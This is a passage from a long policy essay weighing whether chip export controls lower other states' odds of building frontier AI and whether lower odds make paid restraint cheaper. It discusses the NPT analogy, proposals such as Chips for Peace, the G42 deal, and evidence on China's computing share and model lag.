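Some advocates make these claims hard to test by treating apparent failures of controls as evidence in their favour. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models in some respects in early 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that its success made controls more important. FDD takes the black market in chips as proof that controls "bite", and Feith interprets smuggling the same way. These interpretations may be correct. But if China's falling behind shows that controls work and its catching up shows that they should be tighter, neither outcome could count against the case for controls.

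### Who profits from denial

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI risk losing customers to Chinese models that cost much less to use, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Controls that hold back Chinese developers would protect Anthropic's market, and fewer chip sales to China could leave more chips for American developers.

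Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic had put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest". In September 2025 the company stopped serving businesses majority-owned by entities in China or other restricted regions, wherever those businesses operate. It presumably lost some customers as a result, but it could gain more from having weaker competitors. Wang also had a commercial interest, because in early 2025 he ran Scale AI, which sold training data to American AI developers.

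Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its figures on China against other sources. But the argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's word, since Feith and FDD, who don't sell AI models, reach similar conclusions.

### The missing offer

Governments that impose chip controls have not offered to lift them in exchange for an agreement with China on frontier AI, so China has no such deal to accept, however weak its position. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out even a joint pause, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", the Center for American Progress reports. A few days later President Trump dismissed calls to slow AI, arguing that this could let China overtake the United States. KPBS noted that he and Xi Jinping might discuss AI governance at their summit that month, but that would not in itself be an offer to ease the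 controls.

Advocates can reply that a government has to build leverage before using it. Chips that China already owns keep working, and controls on chipmaking tools take years to reduce what its factories can make. A president who waited for talks to begin before restricting anything would therefore have little to trade. Belfield makes this argument for preserving the "chokehold on compute."

This is a fair answer to the charge that controls without an offer are pointless, but it assumes that the leverage will last until someone wants to use it and that China will still be willing to talk then. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, doubts the second assumption. He accepts that the arguments for controls may be sound, but thinks leading with them gives up political room to negotiate.

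A government can also use the leverage from its export controls to seek concessions unrelated to AI. In 2025 the Commerce Department briefly extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. Feith says the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. According to NDTV, that year's truce guaranteed supplies of Chinese rare earths in return for lower American tariffs. The United States gave up a control that had closed a route around the Entity List, and China did not have to promise anything about AI.

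## The case for offering access, as payment or as ordinary sale

A government could offer AI technology instead of withholding it. Some people who favour this would give a state computing power, finished systems or money in return for a promise not to build frontier AI. Others would sell chips without asking for any promise about AI, because they think a country that depends on American chips has less reason to make its own.

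A state that accepts chips as payment for forgoing frontier AI breaks its promise if it then trains a frontier model, but a customer that bought its chips in an ordinary sale can train one without breaking a promise. The seller may even be pleased that the customer's model runs on its hardware.

### What a state keeps if it breaks the deal

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and colleagues distinguish three forms of benefit-sharing: development resources, access to finished systems, and money. These forms have different effects on the recipient's chances of reaching the AI frontier.

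Development resources include computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Frontier developers need all of these, so each could raise a state's odds, but the paper points out that one is of limited use without the others. A large gift of chips may do little for a country with few AI engineers, but could do a great deal for France or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where companies were already pursuing frontier capabilities in January 2025.

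Access to a finished system usually helps a state less in building its own. The state can use a foreign model through an application, or through an API, a connection that lets its own software send requests to the model. The developer keeps the weights, so the state learns to use frontier AI but gets little help in building it. Downloadable weights are more useful to a would-be developer, which can modify them and can't be made to give them back.

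Money is the most flexible form of payment, but the recipient state could spend it on chips. Export controls limit that option, so they complement payment by letting a government offer cash with less worry about how the recipient will use it.

In the earlier example, one state had a 10% chance of building frontier AI. Success would be worth 100 to it and the attempt would cost 5, so it would accept 5 to forgo its programme. Suppose another government pays it in chips that are worth 8 to its ordinary economy but would double its chance of success if it used them to build frontier AI. With a 20% chance, breaking the promise would be worth 15, so the payer would have to add another 7 to keep the state in the deal. If the chips sit in a foreign data centre and the provider can cut off access, the state's chance of success if it breaks the promise stays at 10%, and the original 8 is more than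 enough.

So a payment's effect on the price depends largely on what the state could still use after leaving the agreement. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) warns that badly designed benefit-sharing could let a state abandon an agreement and keep the chips and model weights. The table applies this test to the main kinds of payment.

| What the state receives | Likely effect on its frontier odds | What it keeps if it leaves |
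|---|---|---|
| Chips installed at home | Large, if it already has engineers and electricity | The chips, until they wear out or become obsolete |
| Rented computing abroad | Large, unless the provider blocks big training runs | Whatever it has already trained |
| Training for engineers, data, methods | Gradual | Nearly everything |
| Use of a model through an API | Small | Little |
| Downloadable weights | Moderate | The model |
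| Money | Depends on whether it can buy chips | Whatever it has not spent |

Rented computing looks like the best compromise for the payer. Dennis and colleagues note that providers can adjust or withdraw it, and could classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. But a government that wants its own AI partly to avoid relying on foreigners won't see rented access as full compensation, because someone else can cut it off. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a state that had planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the giver withdrew them.

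An offer also has to contain something the state would not get anyway. At the start of 2025, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so a promise of ordinary access would have given most states very little reason to agree. Cheaper access might be worth more to poor countries. A ChatGPT Plus subscription then cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues put at a fifth or more of average income in low-income countries. But a subsidy would mean almost nothing to the UAE, which is far more likely than those countries to develop frontier AI.

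Rich countries may not want to pay much. In 2023 only five of 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Paying a rival for restraint could be easier to defend to voters than aid, because the payer gets something specific in return, but it could also look like tribute.

### The nuclear bargain

The usual model for paid restraint is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits members to help others develop it if they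 are able.

The treaty also restricts supply. Article III forbids members to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under inspection. This condition applies whether or not the recipient has joined the treaty, so joining gives a state a claim to civilian technology but doesn't exempt it from inspection.

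Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, argue that this bargain has worked remarkably well. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, although President Kennedy warned in the early 1960s that the number would rise rapidly. They think civilian help was important in persuading Egypt not to develop weapons and Ukraine not to keep those it inherited from the Soviet Union. They acknowledge that alliances mattered too, since a state under American nuclear protection has less need for its own bomb. Ukraine also received security assurances, so we can't tell from its decision how much the civilian technology was worth by itself.

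They examine whether a similar trade could prevent a race for AI. In their model, a leader and a laggard do research towards an AI system that would give a powerful advantage to whoever builds it first. Progress is uncertain, knowledge accumulates, and some discoveries harm both sides once someone deploys them. In each period the leader can share some of what it has found.

Cash often fails in this model. A leader that pays in instalments has a reason to continue only while the laggard could still catch up, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree to the deal. A single payment at the start fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology avoids both problems. The laggard's knowledge grows along with the leader's, so it could resume the race if the leader stopped sharing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its side of the deal.

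Export controls that leave a laggard with very poor odds may reduce the payment it would accept, but they also weaken the threat that keeps the leader paying. The laggard might reasonably refuse a small payment because it doubts that the payments would continue.

The size of the gap between leader and laggard also matters in the model. If early advances in AI bring only small rewards, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out, provided the laggard is far enough behind. If early advances bring larger rewards and coming first matters a great deal, the two avoid a race only when the laggard is close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can survive some uncertainty about whether each side is complying. The model simplifies the race, and nobody has tested its results on an actual AI agreement.

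The nuclear bargain also depends on being able to share civilian technology while forbidding weapons. That separation is imperfect, and some scholars worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology. Separating permitted from forbidden uses is harder with AI. O'Keefe points out that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and a chip that runs a hospital's diagnostic software can also help train a frontier model. Members of an AI treaty would therefore need a way to check how each other's chips are used, or would have to share finished services instead of chips.

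### Three designs that combine access and denial

Several proposals for AI borrow from the nuclear treaty and pair benefits for members with controls on everyone else.

| Proposal | What members get | What members renounce | What non-members lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | The right to import the newest AI chips | Frontier training without certified regulation | Imports of those chips |
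| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | A choice of AI services, computing capacity, local training or cash | Frontier AI that fails common safety standards | Chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models |
| The 2025 draft agreement | Monitored chips, safe AI applications and technical help | Training above a fixed limit, and research towards superintelligence | Chips, chipmaking tools and some of their export markets for AI services |

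In Belfield's scheme, a state would qualify for chips once an international AI agency certified that it regulates its frontier developers properly. Governments would first give each chip a unique identifier and enter it in a registry. They would then track changes of ownership, carry out random audits, and eventually add security features to the chips. Belfield would apply the same condition within countries, so that a company refusing oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

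A certified state could still build frontier AI, but it could not let its companies do so secretly or without safeguards. That is a much smaller concession than forgoing frontier AI. Chips for Peace would also require less than that, since its members would commit to common safety standards that cover only catastrophic risks and leave less dangerous systems to national policy.

O'Keefe explicitly describes benefit-sharing as compensation. The states that gain most from AI would pay the others for the burden of regulation, and he wants the recipients, particularly poorer countries, to help decide what they receive. He thinks the offer has to be ambitious because some of these countries feel that the IAEA's civilian programmes delivered less than promised, and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. Controls on non-members would stop them from undercutting the rules. By O'Keefe's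 figures, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so a member that broke the rules would risk losing its hardware supply.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require much more. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The limits would bind the United States and China too. Members could keep using existing models.

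Members would also have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-class chips in a declared facility that is open to inspection. A training run at the banned scale would take about two years on 16 such chips, so a small undeclared cluster would be of little use for cheating.

The draft treats chips and chipmaking equipment differently. The coalition's technical body would normally approve sales of chips between members, and would track them. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, and would consider the risk that the buyer might later leave the coalition. A member could therefore get chips fairly easily while still depending on others for new ones.

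The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains in a separate post how the agreement would attract other countries. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial applications, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs of joining. Outsiders could face import bans on their AI services, sanctions and, if they pursued superintelligence, sabotage. A state that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. In principle, this requirement answers O'Keefe's worry about states that leave with the assets, although a state determined to build superintelligence might not cooperate.

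Penalties for outsiders reduce the payment needed to get a state to join. In the deals discussed so far, a state that refused lost only the payment. Under these designs, it would also lose chips and trade, even if it never tried to build frontier AI. If a state would have joined for a payment of 5, and staying out would now lose it 4, it would join for 1. The penalty works only if the state can't get the same goods elsewhere, which is why the MIRI team wants China inside the coalition. O'Keefe leaves open whether Chips for Peace should admit non-democracies, and notes that China is trying to build its own chip industry.

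### What G42 gave up

No state has yet traded a frontier AI programme for chips. The closest case involves G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. American officials worried that G42's ties to Chinese companies such as Huawei could let American technology reach China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

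Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 the following April. Microsoft's president joined the board, G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security.

The trade grew much larger under President Trump, who visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 as the two countries announced plans for a huge data-centre campus there. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. G42's 100,000 chips a year would have been twice the number of H100-class chips that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed a middle-tier country over three years under ordinary licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved a smaller purchase, letting G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to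 security and reporting requirements.

G42 gave up a Chinese supplier, but neither it nor the UAE promised to stay out of frontier AI, and nobody seems to have asked them to. The case does show that access to American chips can secure a real concession and that a foreign company will accept outside conditions to get it. But G42 probably sacrificed little, because it replaced Chinese equipment with better American equipment. If it had forgone frontier AI, it would have had no comparable replacement.

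The deal also raised the price of any later agreement on restraint, because a UAE with tens of thousands more advanced chips has better odds of reaching the frontier and would presumably want more to give up the attempt. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) supports building data centres in the Gulf but wants safeguards to ensure that the UAE and Saudi Arabia do not overtake America in computing power. But a country could stay far below the American total and still have enough chips in one place to train a frontier model.

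### Selling without asking for restraint

Since 2025 American policy has moved some way towards ordinary sale. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. The government can support approved packages with loans, guarantees and other financing. Its earlier support was small relative to the industry. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy American AI technologies.

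The programme's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. Exporters must still follow the export controls, but buyers do not have to limit their own AI development. The diplomatic appeal may be considerable. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours in January 2026, and presents this as something decades of diplomacy had failed to achieve. Joining such a framework is still a much smaller commitment than giving up a frontier programme.

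The case for selling chips to China is that Chinese developers would come to depend on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025, when the administration was reopening sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, that America should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". Developers write their software for a particular kind of chip, and moving it to another takes time and money. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to switch, and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei lose customers whose money and technical feedback would help them improve.

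Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the same argument in May 2025 by calling the export controls a failure. He said they had given Chinese chipmakers motivation and government support, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia also maintains that China will have AI whatever Washington does, and that the choice is therefore whether that AI runs on American hardware.

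The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research institute whose funders include technology companies, argues that if export controls give the Chinese market to Huawei, American firms will have less to spend on the next generation of chips and Huawei will have more. Designing a new generation is extremely expensive, and American companies pay for much of it from foreign sales. The argument is weaker when chips are scarce, because Nvidia loses much less from a lost Chinese sale when it can sell every chip it makes to somebody else.

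Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China. China, including Hong Kong, brought it about $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. As with Anthropic's support for controls, that interest is a reason to check Nvidia's claims, but it doesn't make them false.

The serious difficulty with the dependence argument is that a country can depend on foreign chips and still use them to build frontier AI. Even if the argument is right about who will make China's chips, selling chips to China makes it easier for Chinese developers to train frontier models now, while any benefit would come later.

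Suppose that a state without imports has a 10% chance of reaching the frontier today, rising to 30% once its own factories catch up, and that with imports the chance stays at 20% throughout. Using the same values as before, selling chips raises the price of restraint today from 5 to 15 but lowers the later price from 25 to 15. A government that wants an agreement soon would lose by selling, while one that expects to negotiate in ten years might gain. If the state builds up its chip industry regardless of imports, its chance still rises to at least 30%, and selling does not lower the later price.

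Beijing was subsidising its chip industry well before the October 2022 controls, so they did not create its wish for independence, although they may have strengthened it. A buyer's dependence gives the seller leverage only if the seller might stop selling. A buyer that understands this has a reason to develop its own chips even while it buys foreign ones.

Selling finished services avoids part of the problem. CNAS recommends helping other countries get useful AI applications to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing power. This lowers the value of a state's own programme without changing its chance of success. If foreign services already give a state 40 of the 100 that its own frontier system would bring, success adds only 60. With a 20% chance of success and a cost of 5, the price of restraint falls from 15 to 7, without any promise or denial.

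That calculation depends on the state trusting that the services will remain available. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries controlling AI could use that control to extract political concessions, as oil producers have done. A government that expects this may place more value on having its own system as its economy grows more reliant on someone else's.

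## Whether controls have lowered other states' odds

The case for denial assumes that a state cut off from advanced chips becomes less likely to build frontier AI. China has been under controls since October 2022, and there is plenty of evidence about its chips and models. There is much less evidence about most other countries, because the United States dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's caps before anyone had to comply with them.

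### China's share of the world's computing power

Estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 15%, mostly because researchers count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) recorded the location of more than 500 large systems. Epoch AI has since used customs records to estimate where chips ended up, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also uses the ownership data but measures the share in electricity.

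| What is counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers by location, April 2025 | 15% | about 75% |
| AI computing power delivered since 2022, including chips China makes | about 10% | 72% |
| AI computing power by owner, end of 2025 | just over 5% | over 70% (five companies) |
| The ownership data, measured in electricity | about 11% | not given |

The two ownership figures presumably differ because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same amount of computing. The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total, as Epoch AI estimates, including them would raise the share to roughly 8%. Even that may be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds, because outsiders can see little of China's data centres.

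On each measure that covers both countries, the United States has at least five times as much computing power as China. Epoch AI also finds that the share owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time. Effective controls would cause such a decline, but it could also happen without them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, so a country that bought the same amount each year would quickly lose share even if every seller were willing to supply it.

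### What Chinese factories can make

Epoch AI estimates in a September 2026 report that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million in 2026, and its chips are much more powerful. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does roughly half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power. The Institute for Progress, a research group that Feith cites, gives a lower estimate of 1% to 2% of American production.

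The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before BIS restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on the stockpile or on smuggling. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

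These figures probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do in practice, because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's chips compare better per dollar than per chip. If an Ascend 950 costs about half as much as Nvidia's B300, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth (the speed at which they move data to and from memory) per dollar. Memory bandwidth often matters more for running a model than for training one.

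Nvidia has lost much of its Chinese market. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), congressional testimony published by the Brookings Institution, reports that Nvidia had at least 90% of AI chip sales there before 2023, and that Chinese suppliers had nearly 41% in 2025. Huawei accounted for about half of the Chinese suppliers' sales. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. The H200 decision had changed little by April 2026, when China had yet to receive a single H200, according to Feith. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year, up from $7.5 billion.

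Huawei can gain market share simply because Nvidia's chips are unavailable, so a rising share doesn't mean that China has replaced what it lost. Some of Huawei's chips also contained more foreign parts than was apparent. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korean companies.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between models is much smaller. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Every model to top it since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

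Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap "effectively closed". It found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, Business Today (2026) reports. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one measures time and the other measures scores. A few percentage points can take months to make up, particularly near the top of a test's scale. The estimated lag also depends on the method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, points out that scores jump when companies release new models, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American one exactly. Comparing it with the next model above or below will misstate the lag, so the writer prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results.

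Tests of hacking ability show a clearer American lead. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) examined the latest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two government institutes gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code on the target, which is the most serious result, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack in a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The strongest American models reached step 28.5, and the two most reliable finished six and seven attempts in ten.

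The assessment is preliminary, covers only hacking, and doesn't estimate the lag in months. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show the most those models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get. But the results are still evidence that the gap hasn't closed.

The gap between Chinese and American models may still be narrowing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AISI, found that two leading Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. On Epoch AI's general index, the best downloadable models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Epoch compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American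 ones, although Chinese companies now lead in open models.

If Chinese models are gaining while China's share of computing power falls, that is evidence against Anthropic's claim that a lead in computing power grows into a lasting lead in AI. But a couple of years is a short time to test the claim.

### Why a large gap in chips can leave a small gap in models

Matching a leader's model later takes fewer chips than building it first. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to match a given model about every eight months. A developer that catches up after seven months therefore needs about 55% of the leader's computing power, and one that takes 14 months needs about 30%. This helps a follower considerably, but not enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power.

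National totals of computing power also exaggerate China's disadvantage in training. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers. A Chinese developer needs only to gather enough chips for one large training run, not to match the American total. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Still, if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, they could reach the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in just over five weeks.

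Chinese developers have also worked hard to need fewer chips. Chan describes models that use only some of their parts for each piece of text, and others that store numbers less precisely to save memory. American companies use the same methods, but Chinese companies need them more. Distillation also helps. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. Chan wants to stop the practice but thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories publish original work that American researchers respect.

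Distillation is much better for keeping up than for taking the lead, because a developer can't distil from a model that nobody has built. The other advantages may also shrink. Epoch AI expects the top developers to take a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years. China's small total supply of computing power would then limit its best developers more than it does now, and the gap between models could widen again.

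### How much of this the controls caused

The best evidence that controls set China back comes from before October 2022. In Senate testimony, Greg Allen, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes what happened to Huawei. In mid-2019 it launched an AI chip that TSMC made with its 7-nanometre process, then among the most advanced in use. Nvidia didn't sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until the following year. In 2020 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei couldn't meet demand. Its chips are now about four years behind Nvidia's.

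SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei now relies on, had a similar experience. It reportedly ordered one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines in April 2018. The United States and the Netherlands blocked such sales, and Allen says SMIC has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years. In both cases a Chinese company was near the front, lost a particular supplier, and fell behind. Other things changed in those years, but it is hard to think of one that would explain the timing as well as the loss of the supplier does.

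The effect on AI developers is less certain. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the problem was bans on advanced chips. He has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same result, because they train on the weaker chips Nvidia made for China. He presumably knows what held his company back, but other Chinese companies are short of money as well as chips. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Even without controls, Chinese companies would probably own fewer chips than American companies.

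Feith suspects that some officials in Beijing didn't want the H200 because they hoped to push Chinese developers towards Huawei. If he is right, part of the present chip shortage comes from China's own industrial policy, and lifting American controls would not end that part.

Nobody can observe how China would have done without controls. Allen thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. The closest thing to a calculation is McGuire's estimate, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, of what future sales would add. Three million H200s would give China more than three times the computing power, measured in H100 equivalents, of the chips Huawei will make in 2026. McGuire supports the controls, and nobody knows whether China would buy that many H200s, but judging by this estimate, unrestricted sales could make a very large difference.

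Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disagrees, arguing that progress depends less and less on raw computing power and that Chinese laboratories adapt to the shortage instead of being held back by it. Its main example is DeepSeek. But the article accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. DeepSeek's success also doesn't show what the company would have built with more chips, and Liang evidently thinks it would have been something better.

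### Whether denial speeded up China's own chips

Controls could lower China's odds now but raise them later if they made China build its own chips sooner. Chan thinks they probably did. China already aimed in 2014 to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030, but in his view American restrictions kicked the effort "into high gear", first under Trump and then in 2022 and 2023. Advocates of denial reply that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway. Feith points out that it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls.

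China had a strong incentive to replace American technology well before the chip rules of October 2022, and relaxing those rules probably wouldn't remove it. Allen dates the change in China's attitude to April 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, which Xi Jinping and other leaders treated as a turning point. In 2019 Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory maker, assigned more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff to replace American equipment. No significant American controls applied to the company at the time, but it expected them.

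To assess how well China has replaced foreign technology, Allen relies on a September 2024 study by equity researchers at Bernstein. They compared the targets China set for its chip industry in 2015 with what each part of the industry had achieved. They found that China was likely to beat its targets for designing and manufacturing chips, but might miss those for chipmaking equipment and materials. Allen concludes that the difficulty of the technology predicts China's progress better than the presence of controls does.

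The study compares parts of one industry, and it can't isolate the effect of the controls because American officials chose to control the technologies that China would find hardest to replace. Slow progress in equipment could therefore come from the difficulty of replacing it, the controls, or both. The study is still evidence against the simple claim that denying China a technology makes it master that technology faster, because progress was slower in some of the areas where denial was strict.

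Controls also hold back the substitutes they encourage. China's chip factories have more customers and more government support because Nvidia's chips are scarce, but they can't buy the best lithography machines. Epoch AI suggests that the boost to Chinese chipmakers could grow, because Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips will find faults in its software that Huawei can fix, much as Nvidia has improved by working with American developers. This process is at an early stage, and Chinese laboratories still take Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

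Epoch AI also considered a scenario with very favourable assumptions about Chinese memory production, in which Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to about 20 times its 2026 output. That is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Domestic substitution may therefore eventually undo much of the damage to China's chip supply without bringing it level with the United States.

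### States with few chips to lose

Most other countries had very poor odds before anyone proposed a cap. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, according to CNAS's April 2026 Sovereign AI Index, cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Their share is even larger for training alone. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that American and Chinese models account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

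Hosting chips doesn't make a country a frontier developer, particularly if an American cloud company owns them. About 18% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China, according to Epoch AI's customs figures, but very little of it seems to have trained a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the cost of training at the frontier grows by two to three and a half times a year. A country whose AI budget grows more slowly than that falls further behind each year, with or without controls.

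A cap can lower a state's odds only if the state would otherwise have bought more chips than the cap allows and could have used them to train a frontier model. Britain, Germany and Japan have the engineers, but the AI Diffusion Rule put them in its top tier, where the country caps didn't apply. Four of the six countries that Egan says America should court as AI partners were in the middle tier: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil. She chose them partly for their strategic importance, so hers isn't a list of likely frontier developers. But it is hard to name many other middle-tier states that might have trained a frontier model, beyond a few small, technically advanced ones such as Israel and Singapore.

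The UAE is the clearest case. The campus it planned in 2025 would draw five gigawatts of electricity, and its preliminary deal was for 500,000 chips a year. If those chips were B300s, which each have about 3.4 times the total processing performance of an H100, they would equal 1.7 million H100s a year. The AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap for three years was about 3% of that one-year total.

On the same assumption, the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 equal about 120,000 H100s. That purchase alone would have exceeded both the basic cap and the doubled cap, so G42 could have bought the chips only as an approved operator, and the company would have been held about a generation behind the frontier.

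The cap would probably have lowered the UAE's odds of building frontier AI if Washington had enforced it, but nobody can say by how much, because the country needed more than chips. The approved purchase amounts to about a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, and the UAE would also need many more experienced researchers than it has. Since Washington approved the purchase instead of enforcing the cap, the UAE's odds are presumably better now than they were in January 2025.

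### How much lower the odds are

The controls have fairly clearly lowered China's odds so far, since nothing suggests that the chip shortage has helped Chinese developers more than it has hurt them. The size of the effect depends on what China has to achieve. No Chinese company has built the world's most capable system since 2023, by Epoch AI's index, and the chip shortage is probably one of the main reasons. But Chinese companies already match such systems about half a year later under the controls, and the controls have not changed the odds of that much.

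No published figure supports a more exact answer, such as a fall from 60% to 40%. Any estimate would have to assume how much Chinese companies would have spent on chips if they could buy them freely, and how well they would have used them. Controls have hardly changed the odds for states outside China and the arms-embargoed group. Most of these states had almost no chance of building frontier AI anyway, and Washington withdrew the one rule that would have limited the few with better odds.

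## Whether lower odds make restraint cheaper

Lower odds reduce the price of restraint only if the other terms in *pV* − *C* stay roughly the same. If controls also make a state value its independence more, *V* may rise enough to cancel the saving, in which case the government that imposed the controls would have borne their costs without lowering the price.

The table shows the price at different values of *V* for the state whose odds fall from 20% to 10%. Its price before the controls was 15.

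| *V* after the controls | Price if *C* stays at 5 | Price if *C* rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 150 | 10 | 5 |
| 200 | 15 | 10 |
| 250 | 20 | 15 |

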